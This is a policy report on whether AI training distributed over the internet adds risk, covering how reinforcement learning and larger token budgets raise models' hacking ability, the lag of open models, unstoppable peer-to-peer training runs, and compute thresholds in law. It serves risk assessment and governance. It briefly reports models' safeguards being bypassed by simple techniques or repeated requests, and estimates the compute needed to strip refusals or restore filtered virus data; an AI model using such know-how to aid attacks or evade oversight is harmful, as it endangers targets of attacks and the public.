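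Prime Intellect's later project, INTELLECT-3, was larger and also used asynchronous RL, but in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks its success "paves the way" for larger decentralised runs, and it does suggest that asynchronous RL works at a larger scale. But Prime Intellect ran the project centrally despite its unusual experience with distributed RL, so finding contributors over the internet may be less practical than using a cluster.

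### How much can RL add to a given model?

Other small projects have reported much larger gains in a single subject. DeepScaleR's developers used RL to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics and announced that it had surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model from the previous year. Another team announced that its 14-billion-parameter model, DeepCoder, had matched OpenAI's o3-mini in programming. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested RL-trained versions of the small DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR showed a robust improvement. Its score rose from 28.7 to 37.0 on AIME 2024 and from 22.3 to 30.3 on AIME 2025.

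Such gains can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves ones it sometimes solved before. To tell which, researchers can give both versions ten attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt is right. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for DeepScaleR and for s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

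| Model and test | Gain over its base with one attempt | Gain with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (RL), AIME 2024 | 9.0 points | 0.2 points |
| DeepScaleR (RL), AIME 2025 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| s1.1-7B (fine-tuning), AIME 2024 | 5.7 points | 13.5 points |
| s1.1-7B (fine-tuning), AIME 2025 | 11.9 points | 10.4 points |

With ten attempts, the original model solved almost as many of the 2024 problems as DeepScaleR did, so on that test RL had mainly made the model more reliable. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions let s1.1-7B solve problems that its base had failed in all ten attempts. The tests are small and the models are far from the frontier, so longer RL on a larger model might do more. Still, the results fit the fact that this kind of RL can only reinforce successes the model happens to produce.

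The cost of finding those successes is easy to estimate. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem, each with a chance q of success. The attempts are useful for training only if some succeed and others fail, which happens with probability:

1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n

With groups of 16 attempts, as in INTELLECT-2, this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a group is useful | Attempts needed per useful group |
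|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 110 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Problems that are too easy are just as wasteful, because a model learns as little from a problem it solves 99% of the time as from one it solves 1% of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The model barely improved until they removed the problems it solved in more than half of its attempts or in fewer than one in eight.

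An internet network could help most when a model rarely succeeds at a task, because contributors can search for successes separately. A project with a hundred times more machines could learn from problems that its model solves about a hundred times less often. Because rare successes take many attempts to find, Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take a growing share of the compute in reinforcement learning. But adding machines can't help with a task that the model never completes.

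The limit is less reassuring for hacking than it may sound, because an attack often depends on completing many steps reliably. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps, and cannot retry, it completes all ten 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes all ten 35% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps. The same training would help much less with biological weapons, where success depends on laboratory work that a program can't check.

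GLM-5.3's progress in hacking is the best sign that this kind of training can work. To copy that progress, a distributed group could download a strong model but would have to build its own practice environments. INTELLECT-2's programming problems were simple enough to run safely on contributors' machines, but Jaghouar and colleagues warn that more complex tasks would need stronger isolation.

Hacking practice would also be harder to check. INTELLECT-2's fingerprints confirm that an answer came from the right model, but confirming that an attack worked might mean repeating it. If anyone could join, strangers would receive the tasks and each new version of the model, so secrecy would be nearly impossible. A few people who trusted each other and owned machines in several places would avoid both problems, but they would have much less compute than an open network might attract.

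### More capability without more training

A model can also become more capable, with the same parameters, when it has more time to work. It can test an idea, read the error message and try something else, or start again when an approach fails. All of this uses more tokens and so more inference compute.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how the number of tokens a model can use affects its hacking ability. It used 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals to estimate time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

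With five times as many tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Frontier models would take ten months to make the same gain at the rate Lyptus found for those released since 2024, whose time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). However, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus repeated only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt, which would have helped even without a larger budget.

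The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget grew by a given factor, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. AISI also found that, in a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, about 8% were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.

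A test that stops too early can therefore make a model look safer than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. This matters especially for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

Models behind the frontier may also benefit from extra tokens. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. If GLM-5.2 gains as much from extra tokens as frontier models do, anyone who can run it could take on tasks several times longer than its standard results suggest.

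Extra tokens are unlikely to help weaker models catch up with the frontier, because stronger models can use them too. AISI says larger token budgets widen the gap between weaker and stronger models, though it shows this with a chart of illustrative data. This is reassuring if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the frontier. But if a fixed level of hacking ability is dangerous, a weaker model could still reach it with a large enough budget.

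### How cost limits the gains

Costs rise quickly when each gain in performance requires multiplying the budget. If a model's success rate rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in its token budget, going from 30% to 60% takes 1,000 times as many tokens. Some tasks may stay out of reach at any affordable price. For example, about $100,000 of work with GLM-5.3 produced no working attack on Chrome.

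A high cost per target limits mass attacks more than it limits attacks on a single valuable target. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a 100-million-token attempt costs $100, which is very little if the target might pay a large ransom. The same attempt on 10,000 organisations would cost $1 million. The attacker can reduce this cost by finding one flaw in a widely used program and exploiting it everywhere.

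*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports tests in which a larger budget helped models more with attack than with defence. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models' success rose steadily with the money spent on each attempt. On a defensive test of searching security records, the strongest models came close to their best results after using their tools about 20 times, and spending predicted success much less well.

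Running a model many times helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempts succeeded. For hacking, they can run a hundred attempts on separate machines, with no fast connection between them, and keep any that break into a test copy of the target. Failed attempts on a live network may alert the defenders. If the model instead produced a hundred plans for growing a virus, someone would still have to try them in a laboratory.

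Training takes a lot of compute up front but can make every later attempt more likely to succeed, while extra inference uses more compute on each attempt. A 10-million-token attempt with a model the size of INTELLECT-2 takes about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP. By the rough estimate above, all of Prime Intellect's experiments together used enough compute for about 60,000 such attempts. Someone with a few valuable targets would probably do better to download a strong model and let it work for longer. Further RL makes more sense for a group planning many thousands of attacks, provided that it improves the model much more than INTELLECT-2's training did.

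## Does distributed training add risk if strong models can already be downloaded?

Someone choosing a model for an attack in late 2026 would have little reason to pick one trained by a group over the internet. The best-documented large distributed run produced a model about as good as Llama 2 70B from 2023, while GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on Firefox, is free to download. As long as distributed runs produce models weaker than the best free download, they give an attacker nothing new. This is probably the best argument against worrying about distributed training, because it holds even if models below the frontier are very dangerous.

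### Marginal risk

The argument is about marginal risk, the risk something adds beyond what is already possible without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, compared with closed models or older technologies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it in six steps. For distributed training, the natural comparison is with the open-weight models people can already download. Take a criminal who wants to break into small companies:

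1. **Specify the threat.** The criminal needs a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in poorly protected networks.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** The criminal can download GLM-5.3 today.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen by November 2026.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A model at the level of Llama 2 70B adds none, because the criminal already has a better one.
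5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Defences against GLM-5.3 should also work against a weaker model.
6. **State the assumptions.** The answer assumes that companies keep publishing strong models, that it makes no difference who trains a model, and that distributed groups start from scratch.

Any of the assumptions in the last step could fail. Kryś and colleagues also recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk. They take no position on whether it is good or bad overall, but think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and good enough defences can be developed.

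People can also claim that a capability is available before it is. In a June 2026 Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Claude Mythos "moot". But GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time, got less than half as far as the leading US models in the simulated 32-step network attack, so a restricted model still offered a great deal more than the free one.

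### How far behind are the free downloads?

The gap between the best open and closed models shows how capable a model from a distributed run would have to be to add risk. Recent estimates of this gap range from three to seven months.

| Estimate | Subject | Gap | How it counts the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Average over every day from January to May |
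| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | From the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that performs similarly |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Back from the date of the analysis |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months | Back from the date of the analysis |

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

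AISI treats the simulated network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them. At list prices, a long attempt at the attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A distributed project therefore has to compete on price as well as ability with models that are free to download.

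AISI could not tell whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By autumn, one open model, GLM-5.3, had come close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on an index of hacking ability that Epoch AI built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. By then, the best closed model had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

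Estimates of general ability use broader indexes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December, scored the same as a closed model released 93 days earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the date to which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later only because time had passed. The measurement date also affects the hacking comparison. Counting back from October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, but the closed models with the nearest scores came out only about four to six months before its weights did. That is close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2, so the higher figure from October does not show that the gap had grown.

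The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average gap rises from four months to six.

Tuning to public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Another difference is that Raschka includes only closed models available to the public, while the hacking index also includes the restricted Mythos Preview.

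The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when the frontier is moving faster, so open models can fall further behind in ability even if the lag stays constant. Suppose the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every d months, and open models are L months behind. The best closed model can then handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open model can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3.

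None of this much changes the case against worrying about today's distributed runs. In early 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Llama 2 70B, the closest match to Covenant-72B, scores 113, while Kimi K2.5, an open model released shortly before Covenant-72B, scores 148. That puts Covenant-72B, the largest documented internet run, about 35 points behind a model anyone could already download for free, over four times the average gap between open and closed models.

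### Will companies keep publishing strong models?

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if the companies that now publish open-weight models stop doing so. Some have already become more selective. Meta became known for its open Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. Alibaba has done the same with some of its stronger Qwen models. Other companies delay publishing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was at first available only from Moonshot AI, which promised to publish the weights later (Willison, 2026).

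Governments could also restrict releases. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. These terms are fairly permissive, but the government could still refuse licences. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal.

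In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called the growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) reports that they want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under such a rule, the Chinese companies would lose customers and might find publishing less attractive, but criminals could still download the models. The chairs also want more American open models. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban over the summer and decided against it, and that a major US laboratory had resumed publishing weights.

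There is little sign that open releases are ending. Even if every Chinese company stopped releasing open models, the capability that distributed training must exceed to add risk would not fall far. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December, and Raschka estimates that it is about three months behind the leading Chinese model.

If all companies stopped, the models already published would still be available, and a distributed run would add nothing until it passed the best of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the leading open models of spring 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. The formula used earlier for matching Grok 4 gives these times for closing a 20-fold gap:

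| Yearly growth of distributed runs | Yearly fall in compute needed | Penalty for training at a distance | Years to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | None | 1.1 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 6 times | 1.8 |
| None | 3 times | None | 2.7 |

These times are probably underestimates, because Covenant-72B used its compute much less efficiently than DeepSeek did, and a distributed group would also have to match DeepSeek's post-training. Still, the wait would be years rather than decades. After that, every improvement in a distributed model would give its users something they could not download elsewhere.

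### Who would test the model or stop the run?

A model made by a loose network can carry different risks from an equally capable one made by a company. A company can test its model, delay its release and warn people about what it can do. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it planned to widen access in stages and published a record of 2,436 flaws the model had found in 269 open-source projects. The UK and US institutes were able to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out because they could arrange it with a company. In a network where nobody is in charge, testing, delays and warnings would all depend on volunteers.

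The loss is easy to exaggerate. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, despite Z.ai's precautions. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after a few more requests. Companies also don't always have to involve the government. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the US framework for voluntary testing leaves out open models. Once a model's weights are published, neither a company nor a network can recall them.

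The bigger difference is whether training can be stopped before the model is released. If tests of a half-trained model gave alarming results, a government could order the company training it to stop. A true peer-to-peer network, whose machines coordinate directly with each other, could replace any that dropped out and keep training. Long, who wants such networks to succeed, calls this the "No-Off Problem", and Kryś and colleagues see no clear solution to it yet.

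They also worry about what happens after training. Governments can pressure the data centres that run large open models for many users, but they might lose this option if a peer-to-peer network ran models as well as training them. However, such a network could run GLM-5.3 as easily as a model it had trained, so this danger comes from distributed inference and would exist even if nobody trained models over the internet.

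No project has yet become this hard to stop. INTELLECT-2 depended on one central cluster, and a company led the Covenant run. For now, a government that wanted to halt a large training run conducted over the internet would usually know whom to contact.

### Building on the best download

A distributed group could download the best open model and train it further instead of starting from scratch. The result may well be better than any other free model. The comparison with Llama 2 would then no longer apply, and the marginal risk would be whatever the extra training adds.

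GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". In about two months, the score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The two scores come from different testers, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is far larger than any distributed project has achieved. Z.ai had its own chips and practice tasks, though, and INTELLECT-2, a distributed project, hardly improved on the model it started from.

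A group whose model was three months ahead of other open models at hacking might keep that lead for only about three months, until ordinary releases caught up. An advantage could last much longer in a subject that companies deliberately avoid. For example, careful developers would probably keep excluding the viruses that were left out of Evo 2's training data, so a group that put them back would add knowledge that ordinary releases would not soon provide.

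A single site usually has enough compute to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. Distributed training adds risk only when a group needs a lot of compute and cannot or does not want to rent it in one place.

### The case for decentralisation

Some people think decentralised training would make AI safer. Long (2024) makes the best-known version of this argument in *Position Paper*, which he presented at a NeurIPS workshop. He accepts that decentralised training gets around attempts to govern AI centrally, but argues that it "reduces rather than increases Frontier Risk". He thinks open training, with many people sharing access and control, is safer than leaving powerful models to a few companies.

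Long's proposal to split a model's parameters so that no participant has a complete copy could also make misuse harder. Nobody could copy the whole model and remove its safeguards in private, as people do with open-weight models. But participants would have to agree on safeguards and enforce them, and the network might be impossible to shut down if they chose badly. Long's company would benefit if the idea caught on. Covenant-72B's developers instead published the weights, which brings the usual risks of an open model.

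The concern about concentrated power does not depend on Long's design. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that leading researchers should not have to join one of a handful of private companies to work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded open alternative. He concedes it would have a smaller budget than the largest companies, but thinks this could push it towards new designs and safety methods that they overlook. Distributed training is one way to get compute for such a project, though a public data centre could also provide it.

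Wider access can help defenders too. ORF Middle East points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking, and nobody can predict which organisations attackers will choose next. Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which cannot change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

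Most of these benefits, like the risks, depend on whether distributed training can produce models better than those people can already download. Hugging Face defended itself with a model it could download, and a weaker one trained over the internet would have added nothing. If companies stopped publishing strong models, distributed training would become more useful to defenders and independent researchers, but also to criminals.

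Distributed training could still offer an advantage over downloading a model by making use of private data. Kryś and colleagues note that people and companies hold far more data than is public, such as conversations and recordings from cars, and are reluctant to give it to AI developers. With decentralised methods, each owner could train on its own data and share only the changes to the model. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad. The resulting model could be useful even if it was weaker overall than the best free download, because it would have learned from data that no other developer could get.

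## Can limits on training compute cover runs below the frontier?

Governments that regulate AI models often start with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. The main thresholds now in law are far above the compute used in any known training run over the internet. A lower threshold could cover these runs, but it would also cover a lot of harmless work and still miss most people who download a strong model and fine-tune it with little compute.

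### Where the lines are

Developers' obligations under the EU's AI Act depend on two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though open models are exempt from some of this. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, even if the model is open.

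These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can inspect models, restrict access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of its other rules, but the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) keeps these dates.

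California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish information about each model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A loose network of volunteers would not have to publish such a plan even if it trained a model that large.

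Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Scher and colleagues expect models below 10^24 to be safe with 2025 methods and wanted some margin for better methods, but they describe their numbers as guesses. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

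Other proposals are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds for their bans, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only the proposal by Scher and colleagues bans post-training above a fixed amount of compute.

The table shows how the rules would apply to some of the runs already discussed if their developers offered the models in the EU and California.

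| Run | Compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Scher and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Below both lines | Not covered | Needs approval |
| Magic's 2026 model | 1.5 × 10^23 | General-purpose | Not covered | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | General-purpose | Not covered | Needs approval |
| Evo 2, for DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Probably outside these rules | Not covered | Banned unless exempted |
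| Marin's 2026 run | 2.5 × 10^24 | General-purpose | Not covered | Banned |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | General-purpose, just below systemic risk | Not covered | Banned |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Systemic risk | Covered | Banned |

Covenant-72B, the largest documented training run conducted over the internet, would have needed about 20 times as much compute to reach the EU's upper compute threshold and 200 times as much to reach California's. Epoch AI's estimate puts DeepSeek V4-Pro just below the EU threshold. If that estimate leaves out some post-training compute, the model could exceed the threshold under the EU's more inclusive count.

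Evo 2 is probably outside the EU's rules for a different reason. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained only to predict the weather or play chess is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. The same presumably applies to a model that produces only DNA sequences, however much compute it used. President Biden's revoked executive order set a separate, lower compute threshold for biological models, but neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 has one.

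### What counts towards a threshold

There is no agreed way to count training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should also include post-training and inference. The choice matters more as developers put more of their compute into RL.

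All three rules count compute from a developer's own post-training. The EU's count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. SB 53 counts the original training plus fine-tuning, RL and other material changes. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's parameters, such as fine-tuning and RL.

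Distillation is harder to handle, because much of the student's ability comes from compute spent on the teacher. The EU's guidelines partly address this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that when a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the compute used for the original. A model distilled with 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 10^26 would therefore still be above the upper line. This rule is easy to apply when a company distils its own model, but a developer who trains on the answers of somebody else's closed model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train that model. The definitions in SB 53 and in Scher and colleagues' agreement do not mention distillation, so they appear to count only the student's own training.

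The rules differ most on fine-tuning someone else's model. In the EU, anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, they only have to document what they changed. SB 1047, an earlier California bill vetoed by the governor, would have treated a large model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning.

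Both lines are far too high for the kinds of further training that could make an open-weight model more dangerous:

| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Caught by the EU's one-third rule? | Caught by Scher and colleagues' limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model | up to 7 × 10^19 | No | No |
| Restoring the viruses left out of Evo 2's data | about 9 × 10^21 | No | Just below monitoring |
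| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 experiments | about 4 × 10^22 | Probably not | Monitored |
| The $1 million attacker that OpenAI imagined | 3.6 × 10^23 | No: about 12% of the original | Banned |

These estimates from earlier sections are rough, so the second row could fall on either side of the monitoring line. The first row is far below the line. A threshold would have to be lower than the compute one H100 can supply in about two days to cover the removal of refusals.

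### The case for watching the largest runs

Heim and Pilz think governments can still oversee frontier training because so few companies own enough chips. They told Transformer that splitting a frontier run between sites would not hide it, since each site would still be large and the fibre-optic cables between them would require visible construction. Companies that rent out chips could also share information so that a customer could not hide a large run by dividing it among them.

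This argument is persuasive for frontier runs, but much of it doesn't apply to smaller ones. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed only eight chips and an internet connection. A better reason to leave such runs alone for now is that they have produced models weaker than others that anyone can download. Regulators with few staff would gain little from inspecting them.

A threshold also has practical advantages over most other ways of selecting models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers can estimate compute before training starts, while a dangerous ability may not be apparent until afterwards. Compute is a single number, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, rather than as a measure of danger, and having some way to update it.

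One reason for that caution is that abilities can improve abruptly as compute increases. GPT-3 models were close to useless at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. The Commission likewise calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

If the filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. In the earlier example of a 2028 model that only matches Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, the Commission might have no grounds to designate the model on capability, even if the model could do serious harm.

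The law also requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold as technology develops. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. That would make sense if the aim is to select the most advanced models, because frontier runs keep growing. To restrict a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to be lowered.

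### How a threshold erodes

Barnett argues that a training threshold works only while advanced models need clusters large enough for governments to monitor and any model trained below the threshold is harmless. Software progress undermines both conditions. Distributed training further weakens the first by letting people combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Modelling published by Barnett's institute, MIRI, in May 2026 suggested that people could carry out training runs above existing thresholds using many small sites.

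How long a threshold lasts depends on how far below today's requirement it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model as capable as Grok 4 were dangerous. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If the compute needed for its capabilities falls by a factor of a each year, they fit under a threshold of T operations after log(5 × 10^26 / T) / log(a) years:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Years after Grok 4, if a = 3 | Years after Grok 4, if a = 10 |
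|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (SB 53) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Lowering the line tenfold would let it pass this test for about two years longer at the slower rate and one year longer at the faster. The Californian line would already be close to failing at the slower rate, and would have failed in the spring of 2026 at the faster one. The table does not show who could carry out the run. Training with just under 10^25 FLOP would still take 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, so a company is likely to do it well before an internet group does.

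Better enforcement may arrive too late to help. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check them. Counters built into the chips could verify these figures, but nobody has a suitable working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the counters. At either rate in the table, a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold before the counters were widespread.

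Scher and colleagues try to address distributed training directly with an agreement that would require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, wherever it is. A single site at that limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% of its chips' peak speed. Smaller groups of chips count as one cluster if they are networked to work together, so dividing a run between sites would not make it legal. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training would have exceeded the limit on its own.

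The difficulty would be finding a run whose organisers ignored the rules. Barnett suggests tightening the limits on the memory and size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to help spot unusual data transfers, or using intelligence agencies. A tighter size limit would make monitoring more intrusive, and Barnett concedes that competent adversaries might defeat the checks on internet traffic. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

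### Should the line go up or down?

Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that a compute threshold fails whether governments keep it fixed or raise it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups and other small developers. Raising it exempts them, but small models keep gaining abilities that once required large ones. For example, Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on some important tests within 18 months.

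Ball thinks distributed training adds to the problem because it makes the full size of a run harder for governments to see. He was particularly worried about rules that require data centres to identify customers who use a lot of compute, since each data centre might handle only part of a run. The information sharing that Heim and Pilz suggest would help, at least among companies that take part.

Ball accepts that thresholds were a reasonable way to get the four or so largest developers to talk to the government, but objects to using them for anything more lasting or burdensome. The first half of the dilemma therefore matters more when the threshold triggers heavier requirements. Asking a start-up to fill in a form is a small burden, and a government could keep a low threshold for that purpose for years. Banning the start-up's training run, or requiring months of safety tests, is much harder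 to justify if most runs above the threshold are harmless.

The Commission faced a mild version of this problem when it drafted its guidelines. It had proposed a lower threshold for general-purpose models, but several of its example models turned out to be research projects by universities and non-profits. It raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP because it did not think the Act should cover such work.

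Scher and colleagues' thresholds would affect far more people. They estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The ban would have prevented Marin, the open project with ten full-time staff, from carrying out its 2026 run. For runs below the banned size, developers would have to hand over their code, give inspectors access to their data, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. It is hard to see how a run spread over 20 owners' machines could meet that last condition. The limit on chips would also affect universities. Ball writes that most have no more than a few hundred chips for all their researchers, which is enough to require monitoring. The agreement allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, so Evo 2 might qualify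 for one.

Puri compared simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns with five common workloads to test whether any limit on compute could separate harmful uses from ordinary ones. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and training a system to recommend advertisements took 10^18 to 10^19. By the usual formula, writing 65,000 short posts, roughly as many as in the Brexit campaign, takes a 7-billion-parameter model only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP. A limit low enough to prevent the posts would also prevent the protein predictions and the training of the advertising system.

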